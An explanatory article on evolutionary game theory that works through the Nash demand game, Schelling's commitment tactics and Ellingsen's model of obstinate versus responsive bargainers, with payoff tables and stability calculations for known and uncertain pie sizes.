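# Obstinate and responsive bargainers: how evolution selects for commitment in demand games

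## The demand game and the two kinds of bargainer

Bargaining theory studies how two parties divide a gain that neither can have without the other's consent. A buyer and a seller face this problem when a house is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and so do a union and an employer, or two governments negotiating a tariff. In evolutionary models, members of a population meet in pairs to bargain, each with a fixed strategy, and the strategies that earn more become more common. A central question in this literature is whether this process favours bargainers who commit to a demand in advance or those who adjust to whoever they face. How the population ends up dividing its gains, and how often it wastes them, depends on the answer.

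### The rules, and why reason alone does not pick a division

Most of these models build on a very simple game that the mathematician John Nash described in 1953, now known as the Nash demand game. Two players face a pie, a surplus of size 1. Each names a share at the same moment, without knowing the other's claim. If the claims fit the pie, each player gets what she claimed. If they exceed it, both get nothing. With x₁ and x₂ for the two claims, the payoff to player 1 is

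x₁ if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and 0 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.

If Anna claims 0.7 and Ben claims 0.3, both get what they claimed. If Ben claims 0.5 instead, the claims add up to 1.2 and both get nothing, an outcome called a disagreement. If both claim 0.3, each gets 0.3 and the remaining 0.4 goes to nobody. A claim of half is a fair demand, anything above half is greedy, and anything below half is modest.

Game theory's usual test for rational play is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither player could do better by changing only her own. Anna's claim of 0.7 and Ben's claim of 0.3 are an equilibrium. If Ben raises his claim to 0.31, the total is 1.01 and he gets nothing; if he lowers it to 0.29, he gets less. Anna would also do worse by changing her claim. The same reasoning applies to any claims x and 1 − x, so every exact division of the pie is an equilibrium, including one that gives Anna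 0.99. It is also an equilibrium for both to claim the whole pie and get nothing, because neither can gain by asking for less when the other has claimed everything.

Nash wrote that the game will generally have "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points" (quoted in Duman and Trockel, 2020, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*).

### The Nash bargaining solution

Three years earlier he had come at the problem from the other end. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set down conditions that a reasonable agreement ought to meet and worked out which agreement meets them. No other available agreement should be better for both players. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both should gain the same. If the players would settle on some agreement and a few of the alternatives then drop out, they should still settle on it. Nor should anything depend on the units in which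 each player's utility (a numerical measure of how much she wants an outcome) happens to be expressed. Only one rule satisfies all of this: choose the division that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ their utilities from disagreement, which Nash set to zero. This is the Nash bargaining solution.

For two players who are alike and who value the pie in proportion to its size, the product is x(1 − x). It is 0.21 for a division of 0.7 and 0.3, 0.24 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.25 for the equal split. This is the maximum, because x(1 − x) equals 1/4 − (x − 1/2)². When the players differ, the Nash solution moves away from the equal split. Suppose Anna's utility from a share x is √x, so that the first slices matter much more to her than the later ones, while Ben's is still proportional to his share. The product √x · (1 − x) then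 peaks at x = 1/3, so Anna gets a third. Testing whether a model selects equality or the Nash solution therefore requires bargainers who differ, since the two coincide when the bargainers are identical.

The conditions describe a good agreement but don't explain how two people naming shares would reach it, which Nash also wanted to explain. The abstract of Nash (1950), *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, an early version of the 1953 paper, outlines one derivation from axioms and another from a model of the negotiation. For the second, he "smoothed" the demand game by allowing claims that slightly exceed the pie to succeed with some probability h, which falls towards zero as the excess grows. Anna now picks x₁ to maximise x₁h. Since she cannot affect Ben's claim, x₂, the same choice also maximises x₁x₂h. The same reasoning applies to Ben. The pair of claims with the largest x₁x₂h is therefore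 an equilibrium of the smoothed game. As the smoothing shrinks to nothing, that pair approaches the division with the largest x₁x₂, which is the Nash solution.

People have doubted this elegant argument from early on. Luce and Raiffa, in their classic game theory textbook, accepted the mathematics but did not see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel object more precisely that the result depends on how the game is smoothed. Nash's smoothing scales down both players' payoffs by the same factor h. If it scales them by different powers of h, the same reasoning leads to the division that maximises a weighted product, x₁ to the power α times x₂ to the power 1 − α. Any division that wastes nothing and leaves both players something maximises this product for some weight α. Anna gets 0.7, for example, when α = 0.7. Equal scaling is surely the natural choice for players who are alike, but then the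 equal split follows from a symmetry that the modeller put in, rather than from rational calculation.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling started from the same indeterminacy. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) observed that at any point in the range of possible bargains, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it. Since the logic of the situation doesn't determine where the two sides will settle, he looked for the answer in their tactics. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

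His main example is the sale of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more and won't believe him if he denies it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would refuse. Once he shows the seller the contract, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In the demand game, the equivalent is for Anna to make it impossible for herself to accept less than 0.7 and to let Ben know. Ben then has to choose between 0.3 and nothing.

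Schelling stressed that this works only if the commitment is irrevocable and the other side can see it. The seller might pay the third party a modest sum to call off the bet, and the haggling would then only have shifted to the seller and the third party. More durable commitments often come from politics. Union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 and want $2 may stir up their members until the officials could not accept less than $2 without losing control of the union or their own posts.

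The tactic can prevent a deal when both sides use it. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter, each letter binding once signed. One signs a final demand while the other's is already in the post. Neither can withdraw, and the demands are incompatible, so there is no sale, although both would have preferred almost any bargain to none. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, support his argument with a formal model in which negotiators can make binding commitments at a small cost. They repeatedly eliminate every choice that is always worse than some other. When attempts at commitment never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them one player takes the whole surplus, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict.

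Staying flexible avoids that collision, but the other player can exploit it. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) analyses a game in which two players divide 12 euros. Both can first commit, simultaneously, to a minimum share, and then one of them, the proposer, suggests a division. If they fail to agree, the proposer still gets 2 euros and the other player gets nothing. The proposer has no reason to commit, because if she waits she sees the other player's minimum and can take whatever it leaves, whereas a commitment might clash with it. But a self-interested opponent who expects her to wait will commit to 10 euros, leaving her with the 2 euros she would have got without an agreement.

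### Obstinate and responsive types

Schelling also sketched something close to a population model. He imagined that only some people belong to a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and that everyone knows who belongs. The members have the advantage because only they can make a final offer. Elsewhere in the essay he remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a man who really is. He did not ask how the cult's size would change over time as members met one another more often.

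In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Tore Ellingsen (1997), an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, put obstinate and "sophisticated" bargainers into one evolutionary model. He found that the equal split prevails when the size of the pie is known, and that conflict persists when it is sufficiently uncertain. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Ellingsen (1995) described the issue as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

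An obstinate type makes the same demand whoever the opponent is. There is one such type for every possible demand, so an obstinate bargainer may be modest, fair or greedy. A responsive type, which Ellingsen calls sophisticated, recognises the opponent's type and makes the best demand against it. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, state this as a rule: against an obstinate opponent who demands d, the responsive type claims 1 − d, and against another responsive type it claims half. The equal split between responsive types is an assumption based on symmetry, since any two demands that add up to exactly 1 are best replies to each other.

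The table below shows the payoffs in the standard demand game for three obstinate types and the responsive type. Each entry is what the type on the left earns against the type at the top.

| | Modest (0.3) | Fair (0.5) | Greedy (0.7) | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fair (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Greedy (0.7) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Responsive | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

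A responsive bargainer always reaches an agreement, but it yields to every greedy opponent. A greedy bargainer does very well against opponents who yield and gets nothing from the rest.

This set-up differs from Schelling's story in two ways. Schelling's buyer chooses to make the bet because he expects to gain from it, whereas an obstinate type's demand is a fixed trait, and whether the trait is advantageous shows only in whether it spreads. The model also makes the strong assumption that bargainers can tell each other's types. Schelling's difficulty was how to make a commitment believable, but here every commitment is believed at once. Ellingsen appeals to some kind of truthful communication between bargainers but, as Dawid and Dermietzel point out, does not explain how it works.

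### Stability and change in a population

We need two things to say what evolution does with these types: a test for whether a population resists change, and a rule for how populations change. Suppose pairs meet at random in a large population with a mix of types x, and let π(a, z) be the average payoff of a type or group a when it meets partners from a population z. If a small fraction ε of mutants with a different mix y enters, the population becomes z = (1 − ε)x + εy.

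The population x is evolutionarily stable if any small group of mutants does strictly worse than the residents:

π(x, z) > π(y, z) for every y different from x, whenever ε is small enough.

It is neutrally stable if no small group of mutants does better, though some may do equally well:

π(x, z) ≥ π(y, z) for every y, whenever ε is small enough.

The weaker condition matters in bargaining because different types often behave identically towards each other. In the table, fair and responsive bargainers earn 0.5 whenever they meet each other or their own type. If the population contains only these two types, selection favours neither, and their shares of the population can drift, meaning that they change through chance or rare mutations.

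As for the rule of change, the most widely used kind, as O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, explains, has strategies with higher payoffs expand and those with lower payoffs contract. The standard version is the replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With xᵢ for the share of type i,

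dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [π(i, x) − π(x, x)].

Suppose half the population is modest and demands 0.3, while the other half is greedy and demands 0.7. The modest earn 0.3 whomever they meet. The greedy earn 0.7 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.35. The population average is 0.325, so the greedy share grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125 per unit of time. The greedy advantage shrinks as greedy bargainers meet each other more often. The equation only changes the shares of types already present, so an absent type stays absent until a mutation introduces it. Under this equation, a population that starts close to a neutrally stable state stays close to it, but need not return to it exactly.

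The replicator equation doesn't specify how types pass from one bargainer to the next. In the original, biological reading, payoffs are offspring, and children inherit their parents' way of bargaining. In a social reading, people copy those who have done well or repeat what has worked for them in the past. Under suitable assumptions, theorists have derived the same equation from both imitation and this kind of reinforcement learning. Ellingsen leaned towards the social reading when he defended his approach. The types can also be computer programs, with a procedure that copies programs that scored well, discards those that scored badly and occasionally inserts a random new one. Dawid and Dermietzel study bargaining this way, with the copying meant to represent imitation among people. These processes run at very different speeds, and they differ in how many others a bargainer can observe before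 copying one and in how often copying goes wrong. The replicator equation averages over such details, and Dawid and Dermietzel warn that procedures that all look consistent with it can lead a population to quite different behaviour.

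## A pie of known size: why the fair demand survives

In the simplest version of the model, everyone knows the size of the pie, and bargainers may demand anything from nothing to the whole of it. The following table extends the earlier one to any modest demand m and any greedy demand g, again with the payoffs of the type on the left:

| | Modest (m) | Fair (1/2) | Greedy (g) | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
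| Modest (m) | m | m | m if m + g ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | m |
| Fair (1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Greedy (g) | g if m + g ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | g |
| Responsive | 1 − m | 1/2 | 1 − g | 1/2 |

To find out which populations last, we can take the candidates in turn and check whether some newcomer would earn more than the residents.

### A population that always gives way

In a population of responsive types, every pair splits the whole pie equally and each player earns 1/2. An obstinate newcomer who demands the whole pie will get it every time, because a responsive opponent's best reply is to claim 1 − 1 = 0. The newcomer earns 1, twice as much as the residents.

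This advantage doesn't fade as the newcomers multiply. When whole-pie demanders make up a share p of the population, they earn 1 − p on average, because they get nothing from one another. Responsive types earn (1 − p)/2, because they get nothing from whole-pie demanders. Whole-pie demanders therefore earn twice as much throughout, even as both payoffs fall. Under the replicator dynamics, p grows at the rate p(1 − p)²/2, so their share rises from 1% to half of the population in about 11 units of time. By then the average payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375, and it keeps falling towards zero.

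This process ends with everyone demanding the whole pie and getting nothing. Dawid and Dermietzel count this state among the Nash equilibria of their model, but it isn't stable. If a small share ε of fair types arrives, they earn 1/2 whenever they meet each other, or ε/2 on average, while the residents still earn nothing. Responsive newcomers would also earn ε/2, but the residents would take the whole pie from each of them and earn ε, so only newcomers who refuse to be exploited can get a population out of this state.

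Fair types spread slowly at first because they rarely meet each other. In the replicator equation, they need about 205 units of time to grow from 1% to 50% of a population in which everyone else demands the whole pie, but only 11 more to reach 99%. Greedy types take over a responsive population far faster than this.

### Unequal demands that fit together

Populations can also settle on unequal demands. In the earlier example of obstinate types who demand 0.3 and 0.7, the greedy lose their advantage as they spread. The two types do equally well when the modest make up 3/7 of the population and the greedy 4/7, because the greedy then earn 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, the same as the modest.

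This arrangement is wasteful. About 33% of encounters pair two greedy types and end in disagreement, and another 18% pair two modest types, who leave 0.4 of the pie unclaimed. Yet no other obstinate type can invade. A fair newcomer reaches agreement only with modest types and earns an average of 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.21. A newcomer demanding less than 0.3 earns less than 0.3 in every encounter, and one demanding more than 0.7 never reaches agreement with either existing type.

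The same holds for any pair of demands m and 1 − m, so many unequal arrangements can persist without responsive types. The fair demand still has an advantage among obstinate types. O'Connor describes a version with a resource of 10 and demands of 3, 5 or 7, in which populations are more likely to evolve the demand of 5 than the unequal pair of 3 and 7. But a population that reaches the unequal pair can stay there.

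Responsive types remove that possibility. A responsive newcomer takes 0.7 from each modest opponent and 0.3 from each greedy one, so it earns

(3/7 × 0.7) + (4/7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.47,

compared with 0.3 for the residents. For any such pair of demands, m and g = 1 − m, the newcomer earns m(2 − m/g) against the residents' m. That is an advantage whenever m is smaller than g, and it disappears only when both demands are exactly half.

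But responsive types don't bring the population to an equal split by themselves. They drive out modest types because they earn at least as much against every opponent, and more against modest and responsive types. Greedy types survive by exploiting responsive types. If greedy types demand 0.7, the population moves towards 40% greedy and 60% responsive, and each type then earns 0.42. Fair newcomers would earn only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so they can't enter.

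A newcomer who demands 0.8 can invade this mix, because it earns 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Greedy types now earn only from responsive ones, so the higher demand always does better than the lower, and the 0.8 demanders replace the 0.7 demanders. The responsive share then falls to 0.4, at which point a demand of 0.9 earns more than 0.8. Each step reduces the responsive share further, and the escalation stops only when bargainers demand the whole pie and almost nobody is left who will yield it.

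### A majority that refuses

Now consider a population with a share x of fair types and 1 − x of responsive types. Every encounter ends in an equal split and everyone earns 1/2. Modest newcomers would earn less than 1/2. Greedy newcomers get nothing from the fair types but their full demand d from the responsive ones, so while they are rare they earn

d(1 − x).

They do better than the residents if this exceeds 1/2, that is, if d is greater than 1/(2(1 − x)). If 40% of the population are fair types, any demand above 5/6 succeeds, while a demand of 0.8 earns only 0.48 and fails. The most extreme demand is always the hardest to keep out, because a greedy bargainer gets nothing from fair types and so does best by demanding the whole pie from the others. A population that can resist demands for the whole pie can therefore resist all greedy demands. This requires 1 − x < 1/2, so the fair types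 must be in the majority.

When exactly half the residents are responsive and the rest are fair, a small group of whole-pie demanders does just as well as the residents. If they make up 4% of the population, with 48% fair and 48% responsive, all three types earn 0.48. But suppose the 4% who enter are half whole-pie demanders and half responsive. The population is then 48% fair, 50% responsive and 2% whole-pie demanders. The responsive newcomers give the whole-pie demanders more partners who yield to them, so the whole-pie demanders earn 0.50 while everyone else earns 0.49. The newcomers average 0.495, more than the residents, so the population fails even the weaker test of neutral stability.

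When more than half the population is fair, small groups of this kind no longer succeed, but how large a group the population can withstand depends on how far the share of fair types exceeds half. A whole-pie demander earns 0.1 when 90% are fair and 0.49 when 51% are fair, and in the second case a slight fall in the share of fair types would let it invade.

### The equal split as the only stable outcome

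Ellingsen's theorem, as Dawid and Dermietzel state it, is that a population is neutrally stable if and only if more than half its members are fair and all the others are responsive. No population is evolutionarily stable. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, describes the same mix of fair and responsive types when summarising the theorem.

The stable populations form a connected set, a line that runs from just over 50% fair types to 100%. A population can move along this line without any change in payoffs, so none of the populations on it is evolutionarily stable. Additional fair or responsive types do just as well as the residents. Even a population of only fair types isn't evolutionarily stable, since a responsive newcomer would behave exactly as they do.

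So the model determines how the types divide the pie, but not their final mix. Dawid and Dermietzel quote Ellingsen: "The unique equilibrium outcome is an equal split".

The payoff table shows why nothing else survives. Responsive types earn more than modest types wherever modest types are present, so no stable population contains modest types. Without modest types, greedy types can earn only from responsive types, and those that demand the whole pie earn the most. If there are no responsive types either, greedy types earn nothing and fair types can displace them.

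That leaves populations in which whole-pie demanders live alongside fair and responsive types. The whole-pie demanders' earnings equal the responsive share of the population, while fair and responsive types each earn half their combined share. All three earn the same only if fair and responsive types are equally common. For example, with 30% fair, 30% responsive and 40% whole-pie demanders, everybody earns 0.3. But if the fair types become slightly more common, the whole-pie demanders earn less than the others and begin to disappear. Only mixes of fair and responsive types can therefore last, and only if fair types are the majority.

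Dawid and Dermietzel describe every mix of fair and responsive types as a Nash equilibrium, including those with few or no fair types. That can't be right, because when fair types are a minority, a bargainer who switched to demanding the whole pie would earn more than 1/2. Their description of the neutrally stable populations does include the necessary condition on the share of fair types.

Ellingsen summarises the result in terms of commitment: evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half the pie. The 1995 working paper describes the "fair" strategy as a rule for accepting offers, under which an agent accepts any share of one half or more and rejects anything smaller. Responsive types are also willing to split the pie equally when they meet each other. Fair types differ in refusing less than half, which matters because a greedy newcomer needs opponents who will accept a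 smaller share.

### Why the population needs the weaker type

The table shows that the responsive type weakly dominates the fair type, meaning that it never earns less and sometimes earns more. Against a modest opponent, the responsive type earns 1 − m, which is more than the fair type's 1/2. Against a greedy opponent, it earns 1 − g, while the fair type earns nothing. The two types earn the same against fair and responsive opponents. Any individual who could choose her type would therefore have reason to be responsive, but the population can resist greed only if most of its members are not responsive.

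A type's effect on invaders is separate from its own payoff. A fair type that refuses a greedy demand gives up 1 − g and gets nothing. The greedy opponent loses much more, and all the other residents benefit if greedy types then die out. Responsive types get this protection without taking the loss from refusing, so the fair majority provides what economists call a public good. People usually leave others to provide a public good, but in this model that temptation disappears once the greedy types have gone, because fair types lose nothing by refusing greedy demands when nobody makes them.

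The standard method of repeatedly deleting weakly dominated types would get the outcome badly wrong, predicting that everyone demands the whole pie. The modest and fair types go first, because the responsive type weakly dominates them. Among the remaining types, demanding the whole pie does at least as well as any smaller greedy demand, so the smaller greedy demands go next. Only responsive types and whole-pie demanders are left. The responsive type is now weakly dominated too, because demanding the whole pie earns 1 instead of 1/2 against responsive types, and both earn nothing against whole-pie demanders. Under selection, a type loses ground only when it earns less than others, and in a population of fair and responsive types, both earn the same.

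Fair types lose ground to responsive types whenever newcomers arrive, even if the newcomers fail. Take a population with 60% fair and 40% responsive types, and let newcomers who demand 0.8 make up 5% of the total. The newcomers earn about 0.30, the fair types 0.475 and the responsive types 0.485. The greedy newcomers die out, as the theorem predicts, but under the replicator equation the fair types' share falls to about 58.6% by the time they are gone. Modest newcomers have a similar effect, because responsive types take more from them than fair types do.

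Whichever newcomer appears, selection can't increase the fair type's share relative to the responsive type, because the fair type never earns more than the responsive type against any opponent. Only chance or new mutations can do that. Repeated failed invasions could therefore shrink the fair majority until a whole-pie demander succeeds. Neutral stability doesn't rule this out, because it concerns one small group of mutants at a time. In Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, which add mutations at a low, steady rate, the equal split repeatedly breaks down.

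### What the result depends on

Several features of the model deserve a check, and some turn out to matter much more than others.

The rule that unclaimed pie goes to nobody matters little. Dawid and Dermietzel instead divide the whole pie in proportion to the two claims whenever these total no more than the pie, so two bargainers who each demand 0.3 receive half each. This helps modest types, and the population of 0.3 and 0.7 demanders shifts to 60% modest and 40% greedy, with everyone earning 0.42 instead of 0.3. But a responsive newcomer earns 0.54 and can still invade. The responsive type also still weakly dominates the fair type, earning 0.7 against a demand of 0.3, while the fair type earns 0.625. The one-half threshold stays the same because it depends only on encounters between fair, responsive and greedy types, whose claims either use up the pie exactly or exceed it.

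The assumption that two responsive types always split the pie equally is more contentious. Khan points out that Ellingsen's responsive agents respond only to obstinate opponents and not to each other. Two bargainers who each wait to see what the other will do might easily fail to agree. But two bargainers of the same type can't average more than half the pie each, so the assumption gives responsive types the best result they could have among themselves and doesn't favor fair types.

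Fair types would have an advantage if responsive types sometimes failed to agree with each other. If they failed one time in ten, a responsive type would earn 0.45 on average from meeting another. In a population with 60% fair types, responsive types would then earn 0.48 on average and fair types 0.5, so the proportion of fair types would grow. A population of only fair types would become evolutionarily stable. The same would happen if finding out the opponent's type slightly reduced a responsive type's payoff.

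Much more depends on the highest demand a bargainer can make. Greedy populations are unstable because demands escalate from 0.7 to 0.8 and beyond, which requires that a greedier demand always be available. This changes if demands have an upper limit D, between half the pie and the whole pie. The analysis of that case below is a calculation from the payoff table, not a finding from the literature.

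Let ρ be the share of responsive types, and let everyone else demand D. The greedy types earn Dρ. The responsive types earn ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)(1 − D). The two payoffs are equal when

ρ = 2(1 − D).

When demands are limited to 0.8, responsive bargainers make up 40% of the population and both types earn 0.32. Two greedy bargainers always disagree, and they meet in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of encounters. A newcomer would earn 0.2 by demanding a fair split, 0.28 by demanding 0.7, and 0.2 by demanding 0.2. None of these newcomers can enter, because they would all earn less than 0.32, and the limit excludes the 0.9 demanders who would have upset the balance.

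The greedy types earn less than the responsive types if they become slightly too common and more if they become too rare, so the mix returns to the same proportions after a small disturbance. This makes it evolutionarily stable, which is a stricter requirement than any of the populations with an equal split can meet.

The equal split also remains possible, and the limit makes it easier to defend. The greediest newcomer now earns D(1 − x) from a population in which a fraction x are fair types, so that fraction needs to exceed only 1 − 1/(2D). The table gives results for several limits.

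| Highest demand (D) | Responsive share in the greedy mix | Payoff to each type | Encounters that end in disagreement | Fair share needed to protect the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 4% | above 17% |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 16% | above 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 36% | above 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 64% | above 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 96% | above 49% |

A population with a limit on demands can end up in either of two very different states, depending on where it starts. Moving from the greedy mix to the equal split takes more than a few mutants. With a limit of 0.8, fair newcomers must make up more than 2/7 of the population before they earn more than the average resident. A strict limit such as 0.6 does little harm, since the greedy mix then wastes only 4% of the pie. A loose limit does much more harm because it allows demands that cause frequent conflict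 but rules out the even greedier ones that would break up the mix.

Such a limit can follow from a small assumption about how responsive types behave when they have nothing to gain, without any explicit rule. A responsive type facing a demand for the whole pie gets nothing whatever it claims, so yielding and refusing are both best replies. Dawid and Dermietzel have it claim zero, which hands over the entire pie. If it made some positive claim instead, the whole-pie demander would get nothing, and the highest demand worth making would be the next one down. That is 0.9 if demands come in steps of 0.1, and 0.99 if they come in steps of 0.01. The greedy mix is then stable, and finer steps make it more wasteful. If demands could get arbitrarily close to the whole pie without reaching it, there would be no highest demand and the escalation would have no stopping point.

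Anders Poulsen found a similar sensitivity in related models. In *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, Poulsen (2004) showed that the efficiency of a simple evolutionary bargaining game depends crucially on how players act when they are indifferent. Under some tie-breaking rules, the whole surplus is wasted as the number of possible demands grows without limit. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) reached a similar conclusion for a two-stage demand game, in which tough bargaining survives and may waste almost all the surplus. Ellingsen's equal split therefore depends partly on responsive bargainers giving up the last of the pie when they are indifferent about doing so.

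## A pie of uncertain size: flexibility, greed and conflict

A bargainer can only demand half the pie if she knows how big the pie is, and often she doesn't. A union may promise its members a fixed raise before anyone knows how the firm's year will turn out. After a bad year the firm may be unable to pay, and the union has to break its promise or strike for money the firm doesn't have. If the union had waited for the firm's accounts, it could have adjusted its claim.

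Ellingsen found that when the size of the pie is uncertain enough, responsive types survive alongside greedy obstinate types instead of fair ones, and some encounters end in disagreement. The reason, in the words of the 1995 working paper, is that "flexibility attracts greediness". A bargainer who adjusts can avoid asking for more than the pie will cover, which is an advantage when the pie varies, but she remains just as easy to exploit.

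### An example with two pies

The following example illustrates this logic but is not Ellingsen's own model. In each encounter the pie is either 1 or 0.6, with equal odds, and only responsive types can see which. Obstinate types demand 0.5 every time, which is 50% of the large pie, 83% of the small one and 62.5% of the average pie of 0.8. As before, a responsive type takes whatever an obstinate opponent leaves and splits the pie equally with another responsive type.

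When two obstinate types meet, their claims add up to 1. They agree if the pie is large and get nothing if it is small, so each earns 0.25 on average. Against a responsive opponent, an obstinate type always gets 0.5. The opponent gets 0.5 from the large pie and 0.1 from the small one, an average of 0.30. When two responsive types meet, each gets 0.5 from the large pie and 0.3 from the small one, an average of 0.40.

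| | Obstinate (0.5) | Responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Obstinate (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Responsive | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Each type does best when it is rare. In a population of obstinate types, a responsive newcomer earns 0.30 while the residents earn 0.25. In a population of responsive types, an obstinate newcomer earns 0.50 while the residents earn 0.40. If p is the share of obstinate types, they earn 0.5 − 0.25p and responsive types earn 0.4 − 0.1p, so the replicator equation becomes

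dp/dt = p(1 − p)(0.1 − 0.15p).

The obstinate share, p, grows when it is below 2/3 and shrinks when it is above. When p is 90%, for example, obstinate types earn 0.275 and responsive types earn 0.31. When p is 30%, obstinate types earn 0.425 and responsive types earn 0.37. The population settles at p = 2/3, where both types earn 1/3.

Disagreement occurs when two obstinate types meet over a small pie. Two obstinate types meet in 4/9 of encounters, and the pie is small in half of these, so 2/9 of all encounters end in disagreement. Each disagreement wastes 0.6, and together they waste a sixth of the total available to share. A population of responsive types would waste nothing and earn 0.40 each, but obstinate types could invade it.

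Responsive types have an advantage over obstinate ones only because they can see the pie's size. If they could recognise an obstinate opponent but not tell a large pie from a small one, their best claim against a demand of 0.5 would be 0.5. They would then earn 0.25 from that opponent, as another obstinate type would. Selection returns the mix to two thirds and one third after any small disturbance, whereas the shares of fair and responsive types drift when the pie's size is known.

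Newcomers with other fixed demands do worse than the residents:

- A demand of 0.1 or less always succeeds, but earns at most 0.1.
- A demand between 0.1 and 0.5 always succeeds against responsive types but succeeds against obstinate ones only when the pie is large. It earns two thirds of its size on average, so a demand of 0.4 earns about 0.27.
- A demand above 0.5 never succeeds against the obstinate residents. At 0.51 it earns 0.17, and at 0.6 it earns 0.20.
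- A demand above 0.6 also fails against responsive types when the pie is small. Even a demand for the whole large pie earns only 0.17.

Since all of these are below 1/3, the mix is evolutionarily stable. The escalation that broke up greedy mixes when the pie's size was known can't start here, because obstinate types still reach agreement with each other half the time, and they would lose all of those agreements if they raised their demand even slightly.

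### How much the pie has to vary

The two-pie example has another stable mix, in which the obstinate types are greedier. In a population of responsive types, the most profitable fixed demand is 0.6, the whole of the small pie. It always succeeds, whereas a higher demand would fail half the time. Obstinate types who demand 0.6 never agree with each other, because their demands add up to 1.2, which is more than even the large pie. The two types earn the same, 0.30, when each makes up half the population, and a quarter of encounters then end in disagreement.

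A newcomer who demands 0.5 can't enter this mix, because it gets nothing from the 0.6 demanders and earns only 0.25. A newcomer who demands 0.4 does exactly as well as the residents while it is rare, but falls behind once it starts to meet other 0.4 demanders, because they earn an average of 0.20 from each other while the residents earn an average of 0.35 from them. So this mix is evolutionarily stable too, and which of the two the population reaches depends on its history. If 0.5 and 0.6 demanders enter a responsive population in small, equal numbers, the 0.6 demanders grow faster and the population ends up in the more wasteful mix.

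The small pie works like the limit on demands in the previous section, because anyone who demands more than the small pie loses half of their agreements. In both cases, a loose limit does more damage than a strict one. The table gives the stable mix of responsive types and obstinate types who demand the whole small pie, for small pies of different sizes and a large pie of size 1.

| Small pie, and obstinate demand | Obstinate share | Payoff to each type | Encounters that end in disagreement |
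|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.30 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 0.18 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 0.09 | 80% |

The gentler mix, with demands of 0.5, is stable only if the small pie is larger than 0.5 and smaller than about 0.695. When the small pie is 0.7, a newcomer who demands 0.7 earns 0.40 while the residents earn 0.39, so the higher demand invades. Within this family of examples, conflict therefore gets worse as the two pies become closer in size.

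In the example, even slight variation in the pie's size undermines the equal split. This is hard to reconcile with Ellingsen's result, which requires the environment to be noisy enough. Suppose the small pie is 0.98 and everyone demands 0.49. Every encounter then ends in agreement, and everyone earns 0.49. A responsive newcomer takes 0.51 from the large pie and 0.49 from the small one, an average of 0.50, so responsive types spread until they are common enough for greedy types to exploit.

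Even a small reduction in the responsive type's payoff would create a threshold. If recognising opponents and measuring the pie took 0.02 from its payoff per encounter, the newcomer would earn only 0.48 and fail. With a small pie of size s, its advantage before this reduction is (1 − s)/2, so the small pie would have to be below 0.96 for flexibility to bring a net gain. The example therefore supports the link from flexibility to greed and conflict, but how much the pie's size must vary depends on details such as how much gathering information reduces the payoff.

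### Players who can choose whether to commit

*On the Nash Bargaining Solution with Noise* (2002), a discussion paper that Güth, Ritzberger and van Damme published in a journal in 2004, models rational players who choose whether to commit. Two parties must share a surplus of random size. Each can commit to a demand before the size of the surplus is known, or wait until both can see it. Committing early risks a breakdown, because the surplus may turn out to be too small.

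The option to wait makes the outcome much less equal. When uncertainty is small, the game has two strict equilibria (each player would lose by changing only her own choice), and in each, one player takes almost the whole surplus. In the two-pie example, suppose the small pie is 0.9, Anna demands 0.9 in advance and Ben waits. Anna always gets 0.9, while Ben gets 0.1 if the pie is large and nothing if it is small, an average of 0.05. Anna would average only 0.5 if she demanded the whole large pie, and Ben would average no more than 0.05 whatever demand he committed to, so neither has a reason to change.

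In a single evolving population, nobody is assigned Anna's or Ben's role in advance. When two players who both act like Anna meet, they get nothing, which is why 80% of encounters in the table above fail when the small pie is 0.9. Two rational players who know which of them will commit can avoid this waste, although one of them ends up with very little.

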